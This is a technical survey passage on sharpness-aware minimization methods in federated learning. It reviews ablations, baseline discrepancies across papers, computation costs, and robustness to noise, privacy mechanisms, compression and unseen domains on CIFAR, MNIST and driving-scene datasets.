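A method that needs more computation per round can still take less time overall if it needs fewer rounds. Fan and colleagues measured the rounds and computation time needed to reach 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1. FedAvg took 786 rounds and 88 minutes. Compared with FedAvg, FedSAM needed 17% fewer rounds but 56% more time, while FedSMOO needed 71% fewer rounds and 37% less time. FedLESAM-S needed 62% fewer rounds than FedAvg but took 47% less time, a larger time saving than FedSMOO's, because it computes only one gradient per step.

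Which method needs the least communication also depends on the data. Lee and Yoon counted the vectors that FedGF and FedSMOO sent before matching FedAvg's final accuracy on CIFAR-100 with five clients per round. At α = 0, FedGF sent 18,000 vectors over 6,000 rounds, and FedSMOO sent 53,600 over 13,400 rounds. At α = 10, FedGF sent 24,000 over 8,000 rounds, and FedSMOO sent almost the same number, 24,800, over 6,200 rounds.

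## Ablations and matched comparisons of federated methods

Most methods designed to find a flat shared model also reduce client drift, so a gain in accuracy could come from either the flatness or the reduced drift. Researchers can partly separate the two effects with an ablation, which adds or removes one component at a time. They can also run the same drift correction with and without SAM.

### FedSMOO, one component at a time

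FedSMOO combines dynamic regularisation, which is FedDyn's correction of the client models, with SAM perturbations that it gradually brings into agreement across clients. In *Dynamic Regularized Sharpness Aware Minimization in Federated Learning*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) added these parts to FedAvg one at a time on CIFAR-10, with three classes per client. FedAvg alone reached 74.08% accuracy. Adding dynamic regularisation raised this to 77.63%, then adding SAM raised it to 80.13%, and correcting the perturbations raised it to 81.58%.

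Nearly half of the 7.5-point gain therefore came before SAM entered. Only the last 1.45 points came from making the perturbations agree, which is the part aimed at the shared model's flatness. The size of each step may also depend on the order. FedSAM, which has no dynamic regularisation, reached 75.51% on this split, a gain of 1.43 points instead of 2.50. (The comparison isn't exact, because FedSAM ran with ρ = 0.01 and FedSMOO with 0.1.)

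The split between drift correction and SAM looks quite different on other data. FedSMOO is roughly FedDyn plus SAM, and MoFedSAM is roughly FedCM plus SAM, so the main results of Sun and colleagues contain several such pairs. These are differences in percentage points after 800 rounds with 10 of 100 clients per round:

| Split | FedDyn over FedAvg | FedSMOO over FedDyn | MoFedSAM over FedCM | FedSAM over FedAvg |
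|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.6 | +3.70 | +1.33 | +1.16 | +0.58 |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.1 | +2.08 | +2.74 | +0.89 | +0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 classes per client | +3.55 | +3.95 | +1.75 | +1.43 |
| CIFAR-100, α = 0.6 | +4.47 | +3.10 | +2.82 | +1.16 |
| CIFAR-100, α = 0.1 | −0.14 | +3.98 | +1.82 | +0.79 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 classes per client | −1.55 | +5.42 | +2.82 | +0.21 |

On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.6, dynamic regularisation accounts for about three quarters of FedSMOO's gain over FedAvg. On CIFAR-100 with strong heterogeneity, dynamic regularisation doesn't help at all, yet FedSMOO is still about four to five points ahead of FedDyn, so drift correction alone can't explain that lead.

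Agreement between the perturbations may not explain it either. *FedFFT* includes new runs of FedDyn with uncorrected SAM. On CIFAR-100, they reached 46.28% accuracy at α = 0.1 and 53.70% at α = 0.6, both only 0.2 points below FedSMOO. On CIFAR-10, the gaps were larger, at 1.7 and 2.3 points. The FedSMOO figures come from its original paper, so the gaps may partly reflect other differences between the two sets of runs.

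### FedSMOO against MoFedSAM

On CIFAR-100, whether FedSMOO or MoFedSAM performs better depends on heterogeneity. FedSMOO scored 0.46 points lower at α = 0.6 (53.92% against 54.38%) but 1.63 points higher at α = 0.1 (46.48% against 44.85%). With 200 clients and 5% participation, it scored 0.06 points lower at α = 0.6 and 3.61 points higher at α = 0.1. Each figure is an average of two runs with a standard deviation of about 0.2, so FedSMOO's deficits at α = 0.6 are small.

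The pattern fits the theory, since clients with similar data have similar gradients and their perturbations therefore need little correction. The drift corrections don't seem to cause the change of sign, because FedCM was slightly ahead of FedDyn at both values of α.

But the pattern did not hold when Xiao and colleagues ran both methods on a different network, WRN-28-4. With 100 clients, FedSMOO was 9.7 points more accurate than MoFedSAM at α = 0.5 but 0.6 points less accurate at α = 0.1. In their runs, MoFedSAM did worse on the milder split (47.14% at α = 0.5) than on the harsher one (49.69% at α = 0.1), which suggests that its settings suited the milder split poorly. The reversal between the two methods is therefore weak evidence about when a shared perturbation helps.

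### Curvature and client divergence

Sun and colleagues also measured the final CIFAR-10 models. Divergence here is the mean squared distance between the clients' models and the shared one.

| Method and split | Accuracy | λmax | Hessian trace | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedSAM, α = 0.1 | 76.86% | 177.18 | 3842.3 | 1.245 |
| FedSMOO, α = 0.1 | 80.82% | 107.44 | 2689.4 | 1.061 |
| FedSAM, α = 0.6 | 80.10% | 142.65 | 3104.1 | 0.866 |
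| FedSMOO, α = 0.6 | 84.55% | 91.46 | 1783.3 | 0.821 |

At α = 0.1, λmax was 39% lower with FedSMOO than with FedSAM, and divergence between client models was 15% lower. Because both fell, this comparison can't show which one raised accuracy. Comparing FedSMOO at α = 0.1 with FedSAM at α = 0.6 is slightly more informative. FedSMOO's client models diverged more, but its shared model was flatter and 0.7 points more accurate, despite the harder data split.

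The learning rate is another possible cause of FedSMOO's lower λmax. Both methods started at 0.1, but FedSAM multiplied the rate by 0.998 each round and FedSMOO by 0.9995, leaving rates of 0.020 and 0.067 after 800 rounds. Because λmax tends to settle lower when the learning rate is higher, FedSMOO's schedule alone would favour a flatter model. A lower λmax also isn't necessary for better accuracy, since weight averaging raised accuracy by nine points in the 2022 experiments without lowering λmax.

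### Five coordinators crossed with four flatness mechanisms

*Bridging Update Coordination and Flatness in Federated Learning* (He, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a much broader matched comparison. It tested four flatness mechanisms with five update coordinators, which are rules the server uses to combine client updates that may conflict. FedFV, for example, removes the part of one update that points against another. If the updates are (1, 0) and (−1, 1), FedFV changes the first to (0.5, 0.5), which is at right angles to the second.

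Each client computes an ordinary gradient g and a perturbed gradient p on the same batch. It trains with p but uploads the averages of g and of p − g separately. The difference p − g is roughly the Hessian times the perturbation, so it carries the curvature information. The server applies the coordinator to each set of vectors and adds the results.

The baseline for each pairing is the same coordinator without perturbations, run with the same data split, initial weights and number of rounds. The table gives the range of gains in mean client accuracy across the five coordinators, in percentage points. Each gain is an average over three random seeds.

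| Dataset | Clients | FedSAM | FedASAM | FedGF | FedGloSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 5 | +0.46 to +0.76 | +0.51 to +0.77 | +0.43 to +0.70 | +0.26 to +0.62 |
| CIFAR-100, α = 0.5 | 20 | +0.07 to +5.42 | +6.71 to +8.43 | +0.15 to +2.30 | +0.40 to +1.22 |
| Office-Home (art, clip art, products, photographs) | 4 | +0.80 to +3.80 | +2.37 to +4.93 | +1.91 to +8.17 | +0.62 to +4.64 |
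| Retina (eye disease) | 5 | −0.88 to +2.56 | +1.36 to +3.41 | −1.96 to +2.60 | +0.46 to +1.41 |

Accuracy rose in 76 of the 80 pairings. The four exceptions were all on Retina, three with FedSAM and one with FedGF. Results on that dataset varied a lot between seeds. For example, FedGF with one coordinator gained 0.40 points with a standard deviation of 4.00. The exceptions and many of the gains on Retina are therefore weak evidence.

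The lowest client accuracy usually rose along with the mean, and both increased in 74 pairings. FedASAM improved both in all 20 of its pairings, and on CIFAR-100 it raised the lowest client accuracy by 7.4 to 9.9 points.

FedASAM's lead on CIFAR-100 is some evidence against the view that methods must aim at global flatness. FedASAM uses each client's own perturbation, while FedGF and FedGloSS, which use global information, gained far less. However, the comparison between these methods is less well matched than their comparison with the baselines. FedSAM and FedASAM perturbed the whole local model, including its final classifier, while FedGF and FedGloSS perturbed only the shared layers. The version of FedGloSS tested also lacked the original's ADMM variables.

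The runs with perturbations needed twice as many gradients. FedFV with FedASAM computed 86,000 gradients on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 43,000 for one gradient per batch. But more training would probably not have helped the coordinators alone close the gap on CIFAR-100. In earlier runs with one seed, they reached their best validation accuracy between epochs 142 and 239 of 300, while the pairings with a flatness mechanism peaked between 255 and 299. This suggests that the perturbations delayed overfitting.

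In the same early runs, 8 of the 13 pairings lost accuracy, so the gains can be fragile. FedSAM with FedMGDA+, another coordinator, lost 1.76 points in these runs but gained 4.57 in the main results. He and colleagues chose each mechanism's settings by validation accuracy, and a coordinator without perturbations has no ρ to tune. Tuning may explain some of the improvement between the two sets of runs.

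Even with the same coordinator, the amount of conflict between clients differed. In the last 20 epochs on Fashion-MNIST, 24.78% of client pairs had conflicting descent directions with FedFV alone, compared with 1.00% when FedASAM was added. Better agreement between clients could therefore explain part of the gain in this comparison too.

He et al. measured flatness directly by moving the trained shared layers increasing distances in a direction that increased the loss, and recording the rise in validation loss. The loss rose less with FedASAM at every distance they tried. At 0.5% of the length of the shared weight vector, it rose by 1.43 with the coordinator FedAWA alone and by 0.54 with FedASAM added. But FedASAM added only 0.60 points of accuracy to FedAWA on this dataset, where the baseline was already at 95.10%. The measurements cover one pair of models from one seed.

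Sending g and p − g separately doubles the upload. This may be unnecessary, because in single-seed runs on Fashion-MNIST, sending only p changed mean accuracy by at most 0.25 points.

The results also come from unusually favourable conditions. Every client took part in every round, so the server's information was never stale. Each client kept a private classifier, so the accuracies are for partly personalised models rather than one shared model. The results therefore give little evidence about performance on a phone network in which a few clients join each round.

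### Filtering the perturbation

FedFFT starts from the observation that clients' SAM perturbations disagree most in their low-frequency components. A client lists the perturbation of one layer as a sequence of numbers, applies a Fourier transform, sets the lowest frequencies to zero and transforms back. For the sequence (3, 1, 3, 1), the zero-frequency part is the mean, 2, and removing it leaves (1, −1, 1, −1). (Apart from the mean, these frequencies depend on the order in which the software stores the weights, which is partly arbitrary.)

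An ablation on CIFAR-10 removed 1% of the frequencies in different ways, with ρ = 0.1:

| Filter | α = 0.6 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (FedSAM) | 81.91% | 74.92% |
| Highest frequencies | 81.66% | 74.81% |
| Random frequencies | 81.97% | 75.09% |
| Lowest frequencies (FedFFT) | 83.02% | 77.53% |

Only low-frequency filtering helped clearly. But results at other values of ρ suggest a simpler explanation than better agreement between clients. These are accuracies at α = 0.1:

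| Method | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 | ρ = 0.15 | ρ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedSAM | 77.91% | 74.92% | 69.38% | 58.49% |
| FedFFT | 78.16% | 77.53% | 75.29% | 71.69% |

At ρ = 0.05, the filter adds only 0.25 points of accuracy, and FedSAM at this ρ is more accurate than FedFFT at ρ = 0.10. Filtering also shortens the perturbation, because it removes components without restoring the length. By linear interpolation, FedSAM would match FedFFT's accuracies at ρ = 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 with ρ at about 0.056, 0.094 and 0.129. One would expect this if the filter mainly shortened the perturbation by around 40%.

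*FedFFT* includes a test that limits the perturbation's length to ρ, but SAM's perturbation already has length ρ, so the limit changes nothing. A better control would shorten FedSAM's perturbation to the length that remains after FedFFT's filtering.

### A different ρ for each client

Rahil, Ahmad and Asif (2025), in *FedSCAM*, vary ρ between clients. Each client measures the average length of its gradients, h, on a few batches and then uses

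ρ_k = ρ_max / (1 + a·h)

where a sets how strongly ρ shrinks. With ρ_max = 0.05 and a = 1, a client with h = 1 uses 0.025 and one with h = 4 uses 0.01. The method reduces h for clients whose updates point the same way as the last global update. It also gives clients with a high h less weight in the server's average.

The ablation separates the two parts. These are CIFAR-10 accuracies after 15 rounds, with ten clients that all take part:

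| Method | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 50.36% | 69.68% | 71.16% |
| FedSAM | 46.92% | 65.09% | 65.40% |
| Client-specific ρ only | 48.77% | 64.65% | 66.50% |
| New server weights only | 48.39% | 70.63% | 70.63% |
| Both | 47.97% | 65.41% | 65.51% |

Client-specific ρ beat FedSAM by one to two points at two of the three values of α, but never beat FedAvg. The formula lowers ρ for every client, so the gains over FedSAM could come from a smaller average ρ. Rahil and colleagues give no error bars, and 15 rounds are too few to judge final accuracy.

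They also measured drift at α = 0.1 and found that FedSAM's client models moved further from the shared model than those of FedAvg or FedSCAM. SAM can evidently increase drift in some settings, so a comparison that ignores drift could underestimate or overestimate the benefit of flatness.

### The same baseline in different papers

Several papers report FedAvg and FedSAM at α = 0.1, with very different results:

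| Source | FedAvg, CIFAR-10 | FedSAM, CIFAR-10 | FedAvg, CIFAR-100 | FedSAM, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 76.00% | 76.86% | 42.64% | 43.43% |
| *FedFFT* | 76.00% (copied) | 74.92% | 42.64% (copied) | 45.53% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 72.57% | 74.06% | 36.76% | 43.50% |
| Rahil and colleagues | 50.36% | 46.92% | – | – |
| Liu and colleagues, in the FedSWA paper | – | – | 45.8% | 40.1% |

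On CIFAR-100, the effect of switching from FedAvg to FedSAM ranges from a loss of 5.7 points to a gain of 6.7. Most reported improvements of later methods over each other are smaller than this.

Some of the agreement between papers is also not independent evidence. Fan and colleagues' FedAvg, FedSAM and SCAFFOLD figures for these splits match those of Sun and colleagues to two decimal places, so they almost certainly come from the same runs.

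The settings behind the table differ. Sun and colleagues drew the clients' images with replacement, which made some classes more common than others in the combined data. Xiao and colleagues used a different network on CIFAR-100 and searched over learning rates for both clients and server. On CIFAR-100 at α = 0.1, SCAFFOLD beat FedAvg by 13.8 points in the runs of Xiao and colleagues and by 1.8 points in those of Sun and colleagues.

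The choice of ρ can decide whether FedSAM beats FedAvg. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, FedSAM reached 76.86% with ρ = 0.01, 77.91% with 0.05 and 74.92% with 0.10, against 76.00% for FedAvg. In this setup, fixing ρ at 0.10 makes the FedSAM baseline three points weaker than it needs to be. Xiao and colleagues, however, selected 0.1 from a grid that included 0.05, so the best value seems to depend on the rest of the setup.

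The gap between methods also changes with the number of rounds. In Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs at α = 0.5, FedACG, which uses momentum without SAM, took 113 rounds to reach 75% accuracy and FedVSSAM took 111. By round 800, FedVSSAM was 4.7 points ahead. The final gap was much smaller on DBpedia-14, a text classification dataset. At α = 0.1, FedAvg reached 92.56%, FedACG 96.44% and FedVSSAM 96.90%, so momentum alone achieved most of the gain.

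Counting gradients changes the order further. Sun and colleagues recorded the rounds needed to reach 74% on CIFAR-10 with three classes per client. Multiplying by the number of gradients per local step gives the relative computation:

| Method | Rounds | Gradients per step | Rounds × gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 723 | 1 | 723 |
| FedSAM | 604 | 2 | 1,208 |
| FedCM | 442 | 1 | 442 |
| MoFedSAM | 298 | 2 | 596 |
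| FedDyn | 424 | 1 | 424 |
| FedSMOO | 194 | 2 | 388 |

FedSMOO needs less than half as many rounds as FedDyn but only 8% fewer gradients. MoFedSAM needs fewer rounds than FedCM but more gradients. These figures measure speed, and a slower method may still reach a higher final accuracy.

SAM's overhead is somewhat smaller when measured in time rather than gradient computations, because computing gradients takes up only part of each round. *FedFFT* reports that a FedSAM round took 1.44 times as long as a FedAvg round. FedSAM matched FedAvg's best accuracy in 718 rounds instead of 800, but took 29% more time. FedSMOO matched it in 28% less time than FedAvg.

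### An experiment that would isolate flatness

None of these comparisons holds computation and drift fixed while changing the sharpness of the shared model. Sun and Tao argue that a correction needs either a bound that links the discrepancy it reduces to the target error, or a controlled intervention that shows the link. For flatness, such an intervention could use FedDyn's correction in every run, with the same data split, initial weights and learning-rate schedule. Control clients would average the gradients of two batches at each step, while the other clients would use their two gradients for a SAM step with a shared perturbation. In a simulation, the researcher holds all the data and can compute the perturbation's direction exactly from the gradient of the average loss.

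Researchers could then adjust the strength of FedDyn's correction until both groups drift equally far. Sun and Tao point out that a client can move away and return, so the distance at the end of a round can miss some of the drift. The match should therefore cover the whole local path. Researchers would compare the shared models at equal training loss, since an unfinished run can look sharp only because the loss still slopes.

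If the SAM runs produced a flatter shared model and a smaller generalisation gap over many seeds, drift and extra computation would no longer be plausible explanations. SAM could still be helping for reasons unrelated to flatness, as it did in the small networks of Wen and colleagues. A third set of runs could test this by lowering sharpness differently, for example with a direct penalty on the Hessian trace. If flatness is the cause, those runs should also generalise better.

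## Tests of robustness to noise, compression and new data

A flat minimum should make a model tolerate small changes to its weights, even if flatness does not improve generalisation. Such changes are common in federated learning, where radio links distort models in transit, privacy mechanisms add noise to them, and compression rounds their weights. Papers on flat minima often call this tolerance robustness. They also use the word for good performance on altered images, on clients or domains absent from training, and under attack by malicious clients, although flatness directly concerns only changes to the weights.

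### What flatness implies about robustness

Suppose Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance σ² changes every weight independently. In the second-order expansion of L(w + ε), the gradient term averages to zero. The curvature term is ½ Σ H_ij ε_i ε_j, summed over all pairs of weights. For two different weights the product ε_i ε_j averages to zero, while each ε_i² averages to σ², so only the diagonal of the Hessian remains:

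average rise in loss ≈ ½ σ² Σ_i H_ii = ½ σ² · trace(H)

Sun and colleagues measured Hessian traces of 3,842 for FedSAM and 2,689 for FedSMOO on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1. If the second-order expansion of the loss holds, adding noise with σ = 0.01 to the weights would raise the loss by an average of about 0.19 for FedSAM and 0.13 for FedSMOO. The gradient term averages to zero even away from a minimum, so incomplete training distorts this average increase less than it distorts sharpness.

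λmax can be a poor guide to random noise. Of the two 100-weight networks compared earlier, one had a λmax of 10 and a trace of 19.9, and the other a λmax of 1 and a trace of 100. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 1 and raises their losses by about 0.1 and 0.5. The worst possible change of length 1 raises them by 5 and 0.5. The network with the higher λmax is therefore better against random noise and much worse against a change that someone has chosen to do harm.

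Changing an input has the same effect as changing the weights, but the equivalent weight change differs between examples. In a model with output wx, adding δ to x has the same effect as adding wδ/x to w. With w = 2 and δ = 0.1, the equivalent weight change is 0.2 when x = 1 and 0.02 when x = 10. Flatness describes how the average loss responds when every example gets the same weight change, so it doesn't limit the damage from changes chosen separately for each input. One attempt to derive a robustness certificate from relative flatness, a curvature measure scaled by a layer's weights, failed.

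New clients and domains have different loss functions, whose minima may be far from the trained weights. A flat minimum of the training loss therefore doesn't guarantee good performance on their data, and in some centralised studies sharper models did better on shifted data.

### Noise in transmission

Jin, Xiao and Li (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning against Model Perturbation in Edge Networks*, added noise to the models that the server sends out (the downlink), to those that clients return (the uplink), or to both. Their method, SMRFL, uses the same local training as FedSAM. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a noise strength of 0.06:

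| Noise | Method | α = 0.05 | α = 0.3 | Identical distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplink | FedAvg | 90.67% | 97.96% | 98.56% |
| Uplink | SMRFL | 96.20% | 98.97% | 99.34% |
| Downlink | FedAvg | 89.18% | 96.69% | 97.93% |
| Downlink | SMRFL | 94.94% | 98.12% | 99.01% |
| Both | FedAvg | 88.27% | 95.99% | 96.57% |
| Both | SMRFL | 92.70% | 97.92% | 98.25% |

SMRFL was the most accurate method in every setting. SCAFFOLD and FedDyn, the other two baselines, mostly did worse than FedAvg. With noise in both directions at α = 0.05, SCAFFOLD reached only 80.31% accuracy and FedDyn only 84.32%.

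This comparison has no noise-free run, so part of SMRFL's lead may be an advantage that SAM would have had without noise. The accuracy each method lost when downlink noise was added to uplink noise provides a partial check. With identical distributions, FedAvg lost 2.0 points and SMRFL lost 1.1, and the losses were almost the same at α = 0.3. But at α = 0.05, where SMRFL's lead over FedAvg was largest, SMRFL lost more than FedAvg (3.5 points against 2.4).

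Jin and colleagues found that downlink noise did more damage than uplink noise of equal strength. Averaging probably explains much of this. If ten clients return models with independent noise, the noise in the average has a tenth of the variance of the noise in each model, but on the downlink each client starts local training from a copy whose noise has not been averaged.

The SMRFL study sought flatness but did not measure curvature. Its plots show a sharp surface for FedAvg and for SMRFL with a small ρ, and a flatter one for SMRFL at ρ = 0.5. Accuracy was highest at ρ = 0.3 on MNIST and ρ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

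### Noise added for privacy

Some federated systems add noise on purpose. Client-level differential privacy limits what anyone can infer from the trained model about whether a particular client took part. For every set of possible outcomes O, it requires

P(O with the client) ≤ e^b · P(O without the client) + δ

and the same with the two probabilities swapped. The number b is the privacy budget, which most papers write as ε, and δ is a small allowance for failure. A smaller budget gives stronger privacy. A budget of 4 lets one client change a probability by a factor of about 55, and a budget of 10 by a factor of about 22,000.

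To meet such a guarantee, each client first clips its update Δ_k, which means shortening it to a length of at most C, and then adds Gaussian noise:

Δ_k ← Δ_k · min(1, C/‖Δ_k‖) + noise with variance s²C²/m in each weight

Here m is the number of clients in the round and s sets the noise level. With C = 0.2, an update of length 0.5 is scaled down to 40% of its length. After averaging over the m clients, the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of sC/m.

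*Towards the Flatter Landscape and Better Generalization in Federated Learning* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2023) used 50 of 500 clients per round, C = 0.2 and s = 0.95, which gives the noise in each weight a standard deviation of 0.0038. Over all the weights of a ResNet-18, the noise vector has a length of about 12.6, while the average of the clipped updates can be no longer than 0.2. With a Hessian trace of 3,000, the noise from one round would raise the loss by about 0.02, and training lasted 300 rounds.

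Their method, DP-FedSAM, replaces SGD with SAM on the clients and leaves the privacy steps alone. Shi and colleagues also tried sparsification, which keeps the largest 40% of the entries in each noisy update and sets the rest to zero, removing the noise in those entries too. DP-FedAvg is FedAvg with clipping and noise, and Fed-SMP adds sparsification to it. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10:

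| Method | Budget 4 | Budget 6 | Budget 8 | Budget 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-FedAvg | 38.23% | 43.87% | 46.74% | 49.06% |
| Fed-SMP | 38.99% | 46.24% | 49.78% | 52.51% |
| DP-FedSAM | 39.89% | 47.92% | 51.30% | 53.18% |
| DP-FedSAM with sparsification | 38.96% | 49.17% | 53.64% | 56.36% |

SAM added 1.7 points at a budget of 4 and 4.1 to 4.6 at the larger budgets. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy from 9.65% to 10.03% at a budget of 4 and from 15.23% to 19.65% at a budget of 10. The setup suggests that the noise level was the same throughout, in which case a smaller budget only meant fewer rounds. The small gains at a budget of 4 therefore don't necessarily mean that SAM copes badly with heavy noise.

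The gain has at least three possible explanations. Shi and colleagues argue that a flatter model loses less accuracy to the noise. But they also found that SAM shortened clients' updates, so clipping removed less of them, which would help whatever the curvature. SAM may also have reduced overfitting on the clients, each of which made 30 passes over about 100 images per round. At α = 0.6, it lowered training accuracy from 93.65% to 90.83% while raising test accuracy from 50.05% to 54.14%. The evidence that SAM produced a flatter model consists of loss-surface plots. A useful control would shorten DP-FedAvg's updates to the same length without SAM.

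DP-FedSAM and DP-FedAvg have the same formal privacy guarantee if they use the same clipping limit, noise, sampling rate and number of rounds, because these determine it. Shi and colleagues argue that SAM improves the guarantee, but they base this on a smaller upper bound they derived for how much one example can change a client's update before clipping.

### Compressed updates

Compression makes uploads smaller but introduces errors. Stochastic quantisation randomly rounds each entry of an update to one of a few levels, with probabilities chosen so that the average result equals the original entry. If the levels are 0.25 apart, it rounds 0.6 to 0.75 with probability 40% and to 0.5 with probability 60%. Top-k compression keeps only the largest entries, so its errors don't average to zero.

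*Gradient Compression May Hurt Generalization* reports λmax for FedAvg models trained with and without compression. With identically distributed data, it was 7.56 without compression, 8.36 with 8-bit quantisation, 8.50 when clients sent the largest 25% of entries, and 8.82 with 4-bit quantisation. Heterogeneous data (α = 0.01) more than doubled λmax without compression, to 17.04, and 8-bit quantisation raised it further to 17.78. The effects of compression are small, and the paper gives no error bars. 8-bit quantisation raised λmax by 11% with identically distributed data but by only 4% at α = 0.01, although the abstract describes the sharpening as particularly strong with heterogeneous data.

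Still, compression should matter more when clients have different data, because quantisation errors grow with the length of the update. If clients have similar data, their updates shrink as training converges, and the errors shrink too. With heterogeneous data, client drift keeps the updates long, so the errors continue to perturb the shared model. These perturbations would raise the loss less at a flat minimum.

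The paper's remedy, FedSynSAM, gives all clients a small synthetic dataset for estimating SAM's uphill direction. The server saves the shared models from the first 30 rounds. It then adjusts a set of artificial images until training on them for a few steps takes one saved model close to a later one. If it succeeds, gradients on these images should resemble the global gradient. Each client then mixes the two gradients:

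uphill direction = 0.9 × own gradient + 0.1 × gradient on synthetic data

The synthetic data gets so little weight that the mixture may not correct a client whose gradient points the wrong way. In the earlier example with gradients of −0.8 and 1.2, the first client would get 0.9 × (−0.8) + 0.1 × 0.2 = −0.70 even if the synthetic gradient equalled the true average of 0.2. The synthetic gradient matters more once a client has nearly fitted its own data and its gradient is small, which happens quickly with one class per client. In the paper's plots, FedSynSAM's direction was closer to the true one than FedLESAM's.

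The researchers trained a small convolutional network on two splits of CIFAR-10. In the first, ten clients held one class each, and all ten took part in every round. In the second, α was 0.01 and ten of the 50 clients took part in each round.

| Split | Method | 8-bit | 4-bit | Top 25% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class per client | FedAvg | 68.38% | 68.55% | 62.72% | 57.50% |
| One class per client | FedSAM | 70.07% | 70.40% | 63.69% | 57.78% |
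| One class per client | FedSynSAM | 71.70% | 71.56% | 68.05% | 63.60% |
| α = 0.01 | FedAvg | 71.47% | 71.32% | 69.67% | 67.11% |
| α = 0.01 | FedSAM | 71.77% | 71.61% | 69.57% | 67.21% |
| α = 0.01 | FedSynSAM | 72.96% | 72.74% | 72.57% | 70.53% |

Plain FedSAM did not reduce the accuracy lost to harsher compression, but FedSynSAM did. When compression changed from 8-bit quantisation to sending only the top 10% of entries, accuracy with one class per client fell by 10.9 points for FedAvg, 12.3 for FedSAM and 8.1 for FedSynSAM. At α = 0.01, the losses were 4.4, 4.6 and 2.4 points respectively. On CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes, FedSAM was slightly less accurate than FedAvg under all four compressors, while FedSynSAM was 1.4 to 2.9 points more accurate than FedAvg.

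FedSynSAM's lead over FedAvg depends on how one counts computation. When FedSynSAM took five local steps and FedAvg took ten, the two computed about the same number of gradients. FedSynSAM still led by 3.2 to 4.9 points with one class per client, and by 0.05 to 0.9 points at α = 0.01 with partial participation. The gradient count leaves out the server's work on the synthetic images.

FedSynSAM also had information that the other methods lacked. For CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, its synthetic images started as pictures from a pretrained image generator. For Fashion-MNIST, they started as random noise, and FedSynSAM still beat FedSAM, so the generator can't fully explain its advantage. DynaFed, which trains the shared model directly on synthetic data, did much worse than FedAvg.

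Compression especially reduced the accuracy of methods that send extra correction vectors. FedSMOO reached 47.13% on CIFAR-10 with 4-bit quantisation and one class per client, over 20 points below FedAvg. The researchers suspect that errors in the compressed corrections caused the gap. On Fashion-MNIST with partial participation, however, FedSMOO was the most accurate method.

The paper reports λmax only for FedAvg. Its evidence that FedSynSAM found flatter models is a set of loss-surface plots, so it's unclear whether flatness or better agreement between clients made the method less sensitive to compression.

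### Unseen cities, countryside and rain

Caldarola and colleagues (2022) tested flatness-seeking methods on semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a driving scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They used Cityscapes, which contains real street photographs, and IDDA, a synthetic driving dataset. The Cityscapes test images all came from cities not used in training. For IDDA, they held out either countryside scenes or rainy ones.

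The score is mean intersection over union: for each class, the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. In these runs each client held images from a single city or a single IDDA domain:

| Method | Unseen cities | Unseen countryside | Unseen rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 38.65% | 36.04% | 24.59% |
| FedSAM | 41.22% | 37.83% | 29.27% |
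| FedASAM | 42.27% | 36.11% | 30.07% |
| FedAvg + SWA | 42.48% | 37.48% | 42.33% |
| FedASAM + SWA | 43.02% | 39.72% | 45.40% |
| SiloBN | 45.96% | 32.77% | 39.67% |
| SiloBN + ASAM | 49.75% | 35.22% | 40.76% |

SAM and ASAM helped in all three tests, though ASAM's gain in the countryside was negligible. The very large gain in rain came from SWA, which was less reliable elsewhere. When each IDDA client held a random mixture of domains, SWA raised FedAvg's score in rain from 27.38% to 47.72% but lowered its score in the countryside from 48.60% to 43.28%.

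Flatness probably isn't the main reason for SWA's success in rain. Adding SWA to FedAvg didn't lower λmax on CIFAR-100, and SiloBN, which is not designed to find flat minima, gained 15 points in rain. Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal signals using their running means and variances, and SiloBN keeps these statistics separate for each client. Rain alters the appearance of the whole image, so unsuitable statistics could easily ruin the predictions, and SWA may have steadied the statistics by averaging the model over many rounds. Caldarola and colleagues report no curvature measurements for the segmentation models.

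Song, Lee and Hwang's centralised study *DGSAM* (2025) shows that SAM can find a minimum where the total loss is flat but the losses of individual domains are sharp. The same thing happens in Sun and Tao's two-client example, where a step of 0.05 from w = 0 raises one client's loss about 40 times as much as the average loss. If new data resemble one training domain more than the mixture, the rise in that domain's loss is more relevant than the rise in the average. Song and colleagues therefore perturb the model domain by domain, and report better accuracy on unseen domains than earlier methods.

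FedSAM does something similar when each client holds one domain, so its separate perturbations might be an advantage on new domains. The rain results fit this idea, since FedSAM gained 4.7 points with one domain per client and 2.6 with mixed clients, but a single comparison is weak evidence.

More recent federated work has added little direct evidence on unseen domains. *FEDTAIL* (2025) proposes sharpness-guided gradient matching for federated domain generalisation with rare classes. In *Sharpness-aware Federated Graph Learning*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained clients on graphs from different fields, such as molecules, proteins and social networks, but tested each client on held-out data from its own dataset. Their method, SEAL, combines adaptive SAM with a penalty on correlated features. Across three mixtures of fields, adaptive SAM alone added 1.7 to 3.1 points to FedAvg's accuracy,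 and the penalty alone added 0.6 to 0.9. These are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of about 0.4 to 0.8. They show that SAM can help when clients are very different, but not that the model works in an unseen field. Li and colleagues plotted the loss surface for one client but did not report its curvature.

### Corrupted images

Caldarola and colleagues also tested their CIFAR models on images with 19 kinds of corruption, including blur, fog, noise and compression artefacts, at the highest of five severity levels. They report that ASAM, with or without SWA, did best at every level of heterogeneity, but they show the results only as charts.

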